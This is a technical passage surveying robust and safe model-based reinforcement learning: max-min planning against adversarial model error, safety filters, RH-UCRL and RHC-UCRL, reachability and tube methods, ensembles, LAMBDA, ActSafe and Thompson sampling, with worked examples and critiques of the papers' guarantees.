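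An agent that observes its position after the first step can meet the requirement. It takes action 1 and lands between 0.7 and 1.3. It then chooses the action, between 0.3 and 0.9, that aims for 1.6, and finishes between 1.3 and 1.9. The second action corrects the first error, so only the second error remains. Over 20 steps, the final position under a fixed sequence of actions could vary over a range of 12, but an agent that corrects at every step would finish within 0.3 of its target.

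A planner that searches over action sequences can't detect this. If the reward is 1 for finishing inside the target and 0 otherwise, every sequence has a worst-case return of 0, so the planner cannot rank the first actions. If it chooses 0 as the first action, the agent lands between $-0.3$ and 0.3. The agent can guarantee reaching the target only from 0.5 or above, so replanning after the first step is too late. Worst-case planning therefore has to optimise a policy that maps states to actions, or at least a plan with corrections built in.

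### Why training may not settle

The usual way to train $\pi$ and $\eta$ is to alternate gradient steps, upwards on the return for $\pi$ and downwards for $\eta$. Even in simple games, this may never converge. Suppose an agent bets an amount $a$ on the direction of a drift $\eta$, both between $-1$ and $1$, for a return of $a\eta$. The best return it can guarantee is 0, which it gets by not betting. With steps of 0.1 times the gradient, the pair $(a,\eta)$ circles this solution about once every 63 rounds without getting closer. If both sides update simultaneously, the pair spirals outwards until it hits the limits.

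Averaging the bets over many rounds would recover the solution here. But averaging relies on the return being concave in the policy's parameters and convex in those of $\eta$, which is not the case with neural networks.

Gradient steps can also stop at a poor policy. Suppose the agent starts at 0, moves once to $a+0.3\eta$, and receives the square of its final position as its reward. The highest worst-case return is $0.7^2=0.49$, at $a=1$ or $a=-1$. But for any action within 0.3 of zero, the worst $\eta$ cancels the move, so the worst-case return is 0. Its gradient is also 0 throughout this region, so gradient steps that start there can't improve the policy.

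The outcome then depends on the relative speed of the two learners. With small steps of equal size, a policy that starts at $a=0.1$ with $\eta=0$ escapes and ends at 1. If the steps of $\eta$ are 20 times as large, the policy stalls at about 0.2 with a guarantee of 0. But if $\eta$ is slow, stopping training too early overestimates the worst-case return. In the first case, $\eta$ has only reached $-0.27$ when the policy reaches $a=1$, and stopping there would give a worst-case return of 0.84 instead of 0.49.

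The order of moves also matters. In max-min, the policy is chosen first and the adversary then picks $\eta$ in response. If the adversary had to pick a single value of $\eta$ first, its best choice would be 0, and the agent would earn 1. No deterministic policy can guarantee that much, so a solver that swaps the order overstates the guarantee. The gap disappears if $\eta$ can depend on the action as well as the state, as the band allows, because the adversary can then oppose a move in either direction. Against a fixed deterministic policy, an $\eta$ that depends only on the state does just as much harm. During training it does less, because the policy can change to exploit an $\eta$ that has adapted only to its previous action.

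### A safety filter with no real opponent

So far the adversary stands only for ignorance of the dynamics. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, apply this pure form of the game to safety. They give unsafe states a high cost and train a backup policy to minimise the discounted total cost while $\eta$ maximises it. A separate main policy pursues the reward. At each step, the filter executes the action closest to the main policy's choice that satisfies

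$$\max_{u\in[-1,1]^p}\ \mathbb E\big[C(\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\Sigma(s,a)\,u+\omega)\big]\ \le\ \xi,$$

where $C$ is the backup policy's worst-case cost from the next state onwards and $\xi$ is a threshold.

For example, suppose the agent is at 1.2, with a wall at 2 and the same error of up to 0.3. The main policy outputs a move of 1, which could take the agent to 2.5. The filter reduces the move to 0.5, so the agent reaches 2.0 at worst, and the backup policy can move it back from there.

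The filter searches over only one real action and one imaginary input per step, while comparable predictive filters search over whole sequences. Even so, the search in Curi's 2022 experiments took five iterations of 1,000 candidates each at every time step. One task was to control an aircraft's pitch, starting at $-0.2$ radians, without ever exceeding 0. Only the filter avoided every violation over 100 episodes. On Half-Cheetah with a speed limit, Safe-CEM, a rival model-based method, also avoided violations but got less reward. Curi attributes the difference between the tasks to the backup each one needs, since the runner can stop by doing nothing but the aircraft needs active control.

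The formal guarantee holds with a chosen probability over a finite number of steps, because unbounded noise will eventually push any system out of a bounded safe region. The guarantee also requires a calibrated model and a backup policy whose worst-case cost tends to fall as the policy runs. Gradient training may find such a policy, but it does not prove that the policy meets this condition.

### RH-UCRL and the real opponent

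A braking car may meet an icy road no matter how well its engineers know how it behaves on ice. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* represents such conditions as an opponent with its own actions $\bar a$, so the dynamics become $s'=f(s,a,\bar a)+\omega$. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, is designed to find the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises the return $J(f,\pi,\bar\pi)$ against the worst opponent policy $\bar\pi$ under the true $f$. More data shrinks the range of $\eta$ but does not weaken the opponent.

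For each pair of policies, $\eta$ gives two estimates of the return. $J_t^{o}$ is the highest return over the band in episode $t$, and $J_t^{p}$ is the lowest. RH-UCRL then chooses

$$\pi_t\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J_t^{o}(\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad \bar\pi_t\in\arg\min_{\bar\pi}J_t^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi),$$

and runs both policies in the real environment. So $\eta$ helps the agent when the algorithm chooses $\pi_t$, even though the opponent is hostile. It works against the agent when the algorithm chooses $\bar\pi_t$, and again at the end of training, when the algorithm returns the policy from the episode with the highest $J_t^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$.

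A small example with two braking policies shows why exploration needs both estimates. The table gives the plausible range of returns on each surface.

| Braking policy | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 7 | 4 to 5 |
| B | 5 to 7 | 2 to 11 |

The columns are the surfaces the opponent can choose, and the ranges show the agent's uncertainty about the returns. On optimistic estimates, B returns 7 on its worst surface and A returns 5, so the agent tries B. The opponent uses pessimistic estimates and chooses ice, because B might return only 2 there. If B turns out to return 3 on ice, the agent switches to A, which guarantees at least 4.

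Suppose the opponent uses the midpoint of each range instead. For B, it chooses the dry road, with a midpoint of 6, over the ice, with a midpoint of 6.5. If further tests confirm the 6, the agent still prefers B to A and the opponent still chooses the dry road. The agent therefore never tests B on ice, and it keeps a policy whose real worst case is 3.

The proof of the regret bound uses the same two estimates. Let $G(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$ against its worst opponent, and let $W_t$ be the optimistic estimate minus the pessimistic one for the pair that the algorithm runs in episode $t$. If the model is calibrated,

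$$G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_t)\ \le\ W_t .$$

The first term on the left is at most $\min_{\bar\pi}J_t^{o}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)$, because $\pi_t$ maximises the optimistic value, and that minimum is at most $J_t^{o}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$. The second term is at least $J_t^{p}(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$, because $\bar\pi_t$ minimises the pessimistic value. The right-hand side depends only on the uncertainty about the pair of policies the algorithm has just run, so the new data reduce it.

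With the constants of the H-UCRL bound, the total regret against the worst opponent is of order

$$L_r\,C^N\beta_T^N\,N^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,I_T},\qquad C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2},$$

where $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_{\bar\pi}$ limit how fast the reward and the two policies can change between nearby inputs. The same analysis shows that the returned policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best guarantee once $T$ reaches $16L_r^2N^3C^{2N}\beta_T^{2N}I_T/\epsilon^2$. The exponential horizon factor is again far too large for practical use: for $N=20$, $C=2$ and all other constants equal to 1, this is about $1.4\times10^{17}$ episodes. For Gaussian processes with a squared exponential kernel, the bound also contains a power of a logarithm, and the exponent grows with the number of inputs. With two state coordinates, one control and one opponent input, it is 42 at $N=20$.

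The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves the max-min problem exactly for any given model. The implementation instead uses gradients through two learned value functions to train five networks: $\pi$, a favourable $\eta$ and a provisional opponent for the first problem, and $\bar\pi$ and a hostile $\eta$ for the second. There is no proof that this training converges. The experiments also fixed $\beta$ at 1 and, like those with H-UCRL, used an ensemble without proven calibration.

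In practice, the learner must also be able to control the opponent during training. For example, an engineer who wants to train on real ice must be able to produce it. This requirement distinguishes the opponent's actions from unobserved disturbances, which the model would treat as noise.

### The experiments of 2021

The 2021 experiments tested three kinds of robustness on six simulated robots: Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Inverted Pendulum, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker. RH-UCRL trained for 200 episodes, and each result combines five runs.

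In the adversarial setting, the opponent applied its own forces to parts of the robot, with inputs between $-10$ and 10. Each trained policy was then frozen, and a new opponent was trained against it for 200 episodes. This is a much harsher test than measuring the return against the opponent from training. On Inverted Pendulum, only RH-UCRL remained robust. Two other methods balanced the pole against their training opponents but failed against new ones. One of them was a variant whose opponent used average predictions, like the second opponent in the braking example. Across the six robots, RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall, although no method had the best average return on every robot. Two earlier model-free methods, RARL and RAP, did poorly even with 1,000 training episodes.

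In the action-robust setting, the agent and the opponent share the controls. The opponent's share was 0.3, which might represent worn tyres or a faulty actuator. RH-UCRL matched or beat the other methods here, but its simpler variants came closer to it than before. The paper suggests that the shared controls may explain this, since the agent's own exploration then provides enough variety for both policies to learn.

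In the parameter-robust setting, the opponent chooses the robot's mass once per episode, between 0.001 and 2 times the normal value for most robots. RH-UCRL's return stayed nearly constant across masses except on Walker. H-UCRL was trained only at the normal mass, and its return fell as the mass changed, most visibly on Half-Cheetah. On Inverted Pendulum, the opponent that relied on average predictions quickly settled on a small mass and kept it, so the agent trained against it did badly at other masses.

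These results support exploring with both players, but the worst-case returns in the first two settings come from opponents trained for only 200 episodes, and a better opponent might lower them. On Hopper, a model-free max-min variant beat its model-based counterpart, possibly because episodes there end early and supply too few transitions to fit a model.

### Adding a safety constraint

With a real opponent, a good worst-case return does not ensure safety. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a second quantity, here called the safety score, whose total $J_u$ must reach a level $b$ against every opponent:

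$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J_r(f,\pi,\bar\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\min_{\bar\pi}J_u(f,\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b .$$

The opponent that costs the agent most reward need not be the one that endangers it most. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane. Suppose another driver can either hold the car up or cut in, the required safety score is 5, and two driving policies give these results:

| Driving policy | Other driver holds the car up | Other driver cuts in |
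|---|---|---|
| Assertive | reward 2, safety 10 | reward 8, safety 4 |
| Careful | reward 3, safety 6 | reward 3, safety 6 |

The careful policy has a worst-case reward of 3 instead of 2 and never falls below 5 on safety, so it is better on both measures. The usual method for constrained problems, the Lagrangian, adds $\lambda(J_u-b)$ to the reward and looks for a suitable multiplier $\lambda$. With one opponent minimising this sum and $\lambda=1$, the assertive policy scores $2+5=7$ when the driver holds it up and $8-1=7$ when the driver cuts in. The careful policy scores only $3+1=4$, so the method picks the assertive policy, which is unsafe. This happens because the assertive policy's low reward and its safety violation occur in different cases, and in each case the other term is large enough to compensate.

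Minimising the reward and the safety score separately would mean the problem is no longer a single game with one opponent. Strong duality, which ensures that some multiplier gives the right answer in ordinary constrained problems, also does not hold.

The algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues, RHC-UCRL, replaces the multiplier term with a rectified penalty, which counts only shortfalls:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_r(f,\pi,\bar\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ b-J_u(f,\pi,\bar\pi)\big)\Big].$$

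If a policy is safe against every opponent, the penalty is always zero and the expression equals the policy's worst-case reward. Exceeding the safety requirement does not raise the score. In the example, the assertive policy now scores 2 and the careful one 3, even at $\lambda=1$. In general, $\lambda$ must be large, because a policy can still make up for a small safety shortfall with extra reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and some policy is safe, the chosen policy's shortfall in the optimistic estimate is at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$.

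RHC-UCRL uses this objective with optimistic estimates for the agent and pessimistic estimates for the opponent. Ganguly and colleagues set $\lambda=T^\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and ½, and prove bounds on both regret and total violation. Both bounds keep the exponential horizon factor. Setting aside the growth of $\beta_T$ and $I_T$, the regret bound grows as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$ and the violation bound as $T^{1-\kappa}$, so a heavier penalty improves safety at the expense of reward. At $\kappa=\tfrac14$ both grow as $T^{3/4}$. Ganguly and colleagues state that both are sublinear whenever $\beta_T^N\sqrt{I_T}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, but $\lambda$ multiplies the regret bound, so that bound is sublinear only if $\beta_T^N\sqrt{I_T}$ grows more slowly than $T^{1/2-\kappa}$.

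The violation bound also counts shortfalls only against the opponent the algorithm played in each episode. The original constraint applies to every opponent, and the opponent that minimises the penalised objective is not always the worst for safety.

Ganguly and colleagues list computational efficiency among the method's contributions but describe its two optimisation problems as "hard to solve directly". These claims are consistent only if efficiency refers to the approximate version, which trains neural networks with alternating gradient steps, as RH-UCRL does. The regret and violation bounds assume exact solutions, so they do not apply to this version.

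The experiments use two small simulated tasks and compare RHC-UCRL only with RH-UCRL. On CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole and stay near the centre, RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On Pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more but remained unsafe throughout, while RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL's violations are unsurprising because it has no information about the constraint. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty works on these tasks, but not that it works better than other constrained methods. The experiments used hand-picked penalties of 30 and 50 instead of the formula for $\lambda$.

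### Exact answers in a few dimensions

For systems with few state coordinates, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can be used instead of training an adversary. It treats the model error as a bounded disturbance and works backwards from the target to compute the states from which some control succeeds against every disturbance. The method solves a partial differential equation in continuous time, and in discrete time it uses dynamic programming with a maximum over actions and a minimum over disturbances.

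In the two-step example, the target runs from 1.2 to 2. To land there despite an error of 0.3, the agent must aim between 1.5 and 1.7. Since it can move by up to 1 in either direction, it must be between 0.5 and 2.7 before the last step. The same calculation gives a range from $-0.2$ to 3.4 before the first step. This range includes the starting point 0, so a successful policy exists, and the first action must be at least 0.8. This method uses no learning rates and cannot cycle.

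Intervals suffice in one dimension, but general problems need a grid. With 100 points per coordinate and 8 bytes per value, a grid takes 0.8 gigabytes in four dimensions, 80 gigabytes in five and 8 terabytes in six. Half-Cheetah's 17 coordinates would need $10^{34}$ points. The practical limit is about four or five coordinates, unless the system splits into smaller independent parts. The result is exact only up to the grid's resolution. It is also more pessimistic than the worst case over a fixed unknown function, because the disturbance may change on every visit to a state. The calculation has to start again whenever new data change the error band.

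Tube-based predictive control scales better with the number of coordinates. It plans one central trajectory with a correction rule and computes a tube around the trajectory, a sequence of sets that contain every state the system might reach. The planner keeps the whole tube inside the constraints, executes the first action and plans again. A Gaussian process can supply both the central prediction and the error band.

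Suppose the plan in the example aims for 1 and then 1.6. Without correction, the final tube extends from 1.0 to 2.2 and violates both limits. If the second action corrects half the first error, the tube shrinks to between 1.15 and 2.05, which is still too wide. Full correction shrinks it to between 1.3 and 1.9, the same range as under the feedback policy.

Tubes describe the reachable states with simple shapes such as boxes or ellipsoids, which usually include states the system cannot reach. The planner may therefore fail to find a safe plan when one exists. Long horizons make this worse if the correction rule cannot contain the errors. If each step adds a new error of 0.3 and the system halves existing errors, the tube never extends more than 0.6 to either side. If existing errors instead grow by 10 per cent per step, the tube extends 17 to either side after 20 steps.

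The amount of data is also limited, because an exact Gaussian process stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of observations. For 10,000 transitions, the matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes, and a single prediction of the error band takes about $10^8$ operations per state coordinate. A planner that evaluates 20 steps in each of 100 iterations would need $2\times10^{11}$ operations per coordinate for every action it executes. The 250 episodes of 1,000 steps that Curi used for H-UCRL on Half-Cheetah would require a 500-gigabyte matrix. Approximate Gaussian processes need much less memory and computation, but the calibration guarantee then has to account for the approximation error.

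## Replacing the set by an ensemble or by samples

An exact Gaussian process requires too much computation once the agent has collected many transitions, so large applications mostly use neural networks. The way to represent a plausible set with them that takes the least computation is to train $K$ networks on the same data and treat them as the whole set. The inner problem then needs no adversary or imaginary inputs, only simulating the policy in every model and taking the lowest, highest or average return. How close this comes to the true worst or best case depends on how much the models differ where data are missing.

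### Building and using an ensemble

The members of an ensemble can differ for two reasons. Bootstrapping gives each network its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded transitions, so each set contains about 63 per cent of the distinct transitions in a large log. Random initialisation starts each network with different weights. Some implementations rely on initialisation alone. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains 7 or 10 networks of identical structure and keeps the 5 or 8 with the lowest prediction error on held-out data.

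The agent then simulates its policy in each member, usually from recorded states and for a limited number of steps. A learned value function estimates the return after the last step. The agent combines the $K$ estimates, adjusts the policy to raise the combined value, and repeats. If it combines them by taking the minimum, each adjustment is a gradient step through the member that currently gives the lowest estimate.

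Suppose five ensemble members predict returns of 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7 for policy A, and 9, 9, 9, 8 and 1 for policy B. B has the higher average (7.2 against 6) and the higher maximum (9 against 7), but A has the higher minimum (5 against 1). B's minimum comes from a single network, whose prediction may reflect a real danger or poor training. Dropping members with large held-out errors removes some bad fits, but the held-out transitions come from the same log as the training data, so they don't show which member is right in situations the log doesn't cover.

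### Easy to evaluate, hard to optimise

Evaluating a fixed policy over $K$ models takes $K$ ordinary evaluations, but it can be NP-hard over a general convex set. Max-max is also easy for finite tables, because the agent can solve one ordinary planning problem for each of the $K$ models and keep the policy-model pair with the highest return.

Max-min remains hard because a single policy must do well under all $K$ models. For policies without memory, this can be shown by a short reduction from the NP-hard problem of satisfying a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The reduction uses one state for each variable, where the agent chooses "true" or "false", and one model for each clause. From a common starting state, each model leads to the first variable in its clause. If the agent's choice there satisfies the clause, the agent earns 1 and the episode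 ends. Otherwise the agent moves to the next variable in the clause, and if all three choices fail, the episode ends with a reward of 0.

The agent cannot see which clause it faces, so it must choose the same value for $x_1$ in every model. It can therefore guarantee a return of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Maximising the average return is just as hard, since the average is 1 only if the return is 1 in every model.

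The reduction uses as many models as there are clauses, so it does not prove that max-min planning over five models is hard. But with a neural-network policy, even planning for one model is only approximate, and taking the minimum over several makes the objective non-differentiable at points where the worst model changes. If a policy with parameter $x$ has return $x$ in one model and $1-x$ in another, its worst-case return is highest at $x=\tfrac12$. Gradient steps of fixed size on the worse model's return jump back and forth around this point, so the step size has to shrink for the policy to converge.

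### One member per trajectory or one per step

How long the same member is kept can matter more than the number of members. Suppose a task succeeds only if two consecutive steps both succeed. One member gives success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for these steps, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.9. If one member governs the whole trajectory, the task succeeds with probability 0.45 with either member. Choosing the worst member at each step lowers this to $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, and choosing the best member at each step raises it to $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. The ratios between these probabilities grow with ten steps, five of each kind.

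| Choice of member | Success over two steps | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One member for the whole trajectory | 0.45 | 0.018 |
| Worst member at each step | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Best member at each step | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Random member at each step | 0.49 | 0.028 |

Over ten steps, the two ensemble members give the task the same probability of success. Choosing a member separately at each step makes the worst-case probability 19 times lower than this shared value and the best-case probability 19 times higher.

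Choosing the member separately for each state and action is the same as replacing the $K$ models by their rectangular hull. This makes the search for a policy easy again, because robust value iteration solves

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{k\le K}\ \sum_{s'}P_k(s'\mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

exactly for finite tables, at $K$ times the cost of ordinary value iteration. The result is a valid lower bound on the guarantee over the $K$ models, but it can be as loose as in the table.

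Letting the choice of ensemble member vary within a trajectory is sometimes more realistic than fixing it, because no single member is guaranteed to be right everywhere. The true dynamics may resemble one member on wet roads and another on gravel. Five members combined freely over ten unrelated regions give $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, different models. If a shared cause such as tyre grip links the regions, choosing one member for the whole trajectory is better.

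Drawing a member at random at each step amounts to simulating one model, the average of all $K$, and so treats epistemic uncertainty as if it were randomness in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) calls this scheme TS1 and also offers TS∞, in which each simulated trajectory keeps the same member throughout. The paper points out that TS∞ fits dynamics that do not change over time and allows the two kinds of uncertainty to be separated. Trajectories from the same member differ only because of randomness, and the remaining differences between members are epistemic.

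Keeping one member per trajectory also lets a policy with memory learn which member is generating the trajectory. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses this in an algorithm called NEUBAY, which maximises the average return over the ensemble. In the paper's simplest test, the logged data cover only one arm of a two-armed slot machine, which pays out half the time. The trained policy briefly tries the other arm and then commits to whichever seems better. A sufficiently cautious agent never tries the other arm, even though doing so loses only a little if that arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

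Memory did not help everywhere in their larger experiments. On simulated walking and running tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of logged data, the policy with memory averaged 80.1 and the one without it averaged 75.8. On similar tasks from NeoRL, another collection, the policy without memory scored slightly higher, at 66.8 against 64.7.

### LAMBDA: the best sample for reward, the worst for safety

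An agent that explores under a safety limit has reason to use the maximum in two ways. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, present LAMBDA, which solves

$$\max_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P')\le d,$$

where $C$ is the total safety cost and $d$ its limit. The most favourable model for reward and the least favourable one for safety can be different.

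LAMBDA learns from camera images, and its world model is a large network that compresses each image into a state and predicts how that state changes. Training several copies would take a lot of computation, so LAMBDA trains only one and uses a method called SWAG to fit a normal distribution to the weights it passes through during training. Sampling from this distribution gives as many models as needed.

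For each starting state, LAMBDA draws five models and simulates 15 steps in each with the same policy. Learned value functions estimate the reward and cost beyond those steps. LAMBDA then takes the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, of the five cost estimates. It updates the policy by gradient steps that raise the reward estimate, with a penalty on costs above the limit. The model is thus fixed for 15 steps, but the estimate for later steps may rest on a different model because the value functions are trained on the same maxima.

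LAMBDA's published procedure simulates only one trajectory per sampled model, so the highest return depends partly on chance. Even if the five models were identical, the highest of five normally distributed returns would exceed their mean by 1.16 standard deviations on average. In a noisy environment, some of LAMBDA's optimism and pessimism therefore reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

In the 2022 experiments, LAMBDA was the only method to meet the cost limit on all six tasks of the Safety-Gym benchmark, where simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. Its average reward was 1.53 times that of an agent trained without a limit. The figure for CPO, a model-free method that exceeded the limit on every task, was 0.70. LAMBDA's lead comes from one task, which uses a four-legged robot. On the other five, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and CPO 0.98, so LAMBDA gave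 up some reward there to stay within the limit. Two other model-free methods, which exceeded the limit less often than CPO, averaged only 0.38 and 0.17 on these five tasks.

As and colleagues also replaced the maxima with an average over the five samples. This version was generally less safe and earned less reward, and it failed completely on the button task. LAMBDA itself failed to push the box to its goal. It succeeded when the box was made partly transparent, so the failure came from the box hiding the goal from the camera, not from the choice of models.

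However, LAMBDA meets the cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode only at the end of training. Its final policies had an average cost of 16, but the average during training works out at 36.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) addresses this shortcoming. Its algorithm first explores where the models disagree most, using only policies whose worst plausible cost stays within the limit, and pursues reward later. Given a calibrated Gaussian process and a known set of safe policies to start from, every episode provably meets the limit on expected cost with high probability. The proof doesn't cover the version for camera images, which uses an ensemble of world models instead.

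In 2024 experiments, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA but had much lower safety costs during learning. All methods had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not count, because a network with random weights cannot predict which actions are dangerous. If a real robot must be safe from its first step, the warm-up data would have to come from a simulator or supervised operation.

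### A pessimistic agent with a full posterior

LAMBDA's five samples roughly approximate a posterior, the distribution that gives each model's probability given the data. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study what a minimum over models can achieve when the agent knows the posterior exactly. Their agent considers a countable set of world models, whose predictions may depend on the whole history instead of only a current state. At each time step, it selects models in decreasing order of posterior probability until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models. Although the agent repeats the selection at every step, each worst case uses a single model for the entire future, whereas a rectangular hull results from choosing a model separately at each step.

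For example, suppose four models have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. A familiar routine returns 0.5 under all of them, while a new plan returns 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. With $\beta=0.8$ the agent considers only the first two models and adopts the new plan, which returns at least 0.8 under both. With $\beta=0.9$ it also considers the third and keeps to the routine.

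An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, such as a human operator, who can act on its behalf. At each step the agent samples a world model and a guess at the mentor's policy. If the guessed policy's return in that model exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. This works because every model that stays near the top of the ranking eventually makes the same predictions as the true environment for the actions actually taken.

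The safety result is that, for any complexity class of events, the designers can choose the model class and $\beta$ so that, with high probability, the agent never causes an event in that class that has never happened before, even if nobody specified the event in advance. Intuitively, the data cannot refute a model that matches the truth until the event and predicts no reward afterwards. A sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers that model, so it avoids the event.

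An ensemble of five networks gives no such protection, because training does not select for models that predict disaster after an unprecedented event. The theorem also requires the true environment to be in the model class, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable.

They also restrict it to deterministic policies, arguing that one of these is always optimal. That is true for a single model but not for a minimum over several. In the earlier example with two models and a policy with memory, a deterministic first choice fails under one of the models and lowers the guarantee from 4.29 to 3.84.

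### Thompson sampling

For exploration, an agent can avoid the inner problem by using Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, it draws one model from the posterior and plans as if that model were true. It then runs the policy and updates the posterior. Each episode therefore requires only ordinary planning with one known model.

The argument for this is almost as short as the one for optimism. Let $\tilde P_t$ be the sampled model and $\pi_t$ its best policy. Given the data so far, $\tilde P_t$ and the true dynamics $P^*$ have the same distribution, so their best achievable returns also have the same expectation. Hence

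$$\mathbb E\big[R(\pi^*,P^*)-R(\pi_t,P^*)\big]=\mathbb E\big[R(\pi_t,\tilde P_t)-R(\pi_t,P^*)\big].$$

As with optimism, the loss is large only where the new data are informative. But the guarantee is weaker, because this equation holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, whereas optimism limits the regret in every environment in the plausible set. An average guarantee gives no protection in the worst case, so Thompson sampling is unsuitable for learning from a fixed log or meeting a safety limit.

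In the delivery example, the optimistic robot tries the shortcut on its first trip. A robot that uses Thompson sampling and believes the floor is equally likely to be firm or soft has a one-half probability of trying the shortcut on each trip until its first attempt, which comes on the second trip on average.

### Why a few networks are not posterior samples

In practice, agents often draw a member of an ensemble instead of a true posterior sample. One problem is that ensembles are small. Suppose the data leave a 10 per cent chance that the shortcut is firm. True posterior sampling makes a fresh draw for every trip, so it tries the shortcut within ten trips on average. But if five members are drawn once from the same posterior, there is a 59 per cent chance ($0.9^5$) that all of them have a soft floor. In that case the robot never takes the shortcut and collects no data about it, so retraining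 the same five networks is unlikely to change their predictions. Restarting some of them from new random weights would help, but would require more training.

The same arithmetic applies to safety. If a hazard exists in 10 per cent of the plausible models, five independent samples miss it 59 per cent of the time. It takes 22 samples for a 90 per cent chance of including it.

Trained networks are also not independent draws. They share an architecture, a training method and the same gaps in the data, so their predictions may agree far from the data without any evidence. Suppose each member of an ensemble is a linear model that predicts a car's braking distance, and one input records whether the car is towing a trailer. No car in the log towed one, so this input is always 0. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, reduces the weight on this input to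 zero in every member. All members then predict that a trailer makes no difference. Bootstrapping cannot help, because every resampled log has the same gap.

Without weight decay, the trailer's weight keeps its random initial value in each member. The members then disagree by an amount that depends on the scale the programmer chose for the initial weights. One remedy is to draw each member's weights from a prior and pull them towards those values instead of towards zero. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, this gives exact posterior samples if one also adds fresh noise to each member's training targets. This result does not hold for neural networks in general.

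Ensemble members do not always collapse to agreement. In the slot-machine test of Ni and colleagues, they disagreed about ten times as much on the unseen arm as on the recorded one. This is encouraging, but a single untried action is much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a slightly unusual combination of many sensor readings.

HOT-GP, the algorithm in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, uses a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty has a direct statistical meaning. A neural network supplies the mean prediction to handle complicated dynamics, and the Gaussian process models the error around it. The combined model predicts the next state and the reward jointly, so it also learns how their errors are correlated.

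At each simulated step, HOT-GP draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted distribution and computes the expected next state given that reward. Suppose the reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the next position has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. If the algorithm draws a reward of 1.6, the expected position moves to about 2.29. Without the correlation it would stay at 2, and the simulated reward would be high without any change in the state that could explain it.

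The argument for posterior sampling does not apply to HOT-GP, although its name refers to Thompson sampling, because HOT-GP draws a new sample at each step and is designed to favour high rewards. It is also optimistic only about the immediate reward.

In 2024, HOT-GP took 250,000 steps on Half-Cheetah to match the final performance that SAC, a model-free method, reached in 3 million. It also learned much faster than an ensemble method on a version of Reacher that rewards the arm only near its target. It did no better than greedy exploitation in a simple maze. Its most optimistic setting did best in a harder maze, but with only five seeds. The baseline labelled "Thompson sampling" also used HOT-GP's optimistic rewards, so these experiments do not compare HOT-GP with classical Thompson sampling.

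### How many members are enough

Recent evidence on ensemble size depends on how the agent uses the ensemble. Ni and colleagues trained NEUBAY with 5, 20 and 100 members and obtained these average scores:

| Benchmark | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 65.9 | 71.6 | 80.1 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 59.8 | 60.3 | 64.7 |
| D4RL robot hand | 32.6 | 30.0 | 42.2 |
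| D4RL maze | 28.8 | 33.2 | 43.2 |

An ensemble of 100 members did best on every benchmark, and training it on a typical dataset took six hours on one graphics processor. The comparison somewhat favours the large ensemble, because the other settings had been tuned for 100 members. NEUBAY is also unusually demanding, because its simulated trajectories often run for 64 to 512 steps with the same member, which gives small errors time to grow, and its policy has to be trained for every environment it might face.

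By contrast, *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a single model did worse than an ensemble, but found no clear difference between ensembles of 3, 5 and 7 models. It uses the ensemble to learn a representation of the data, which requires accurate predictions more than a wide range of possibilities.

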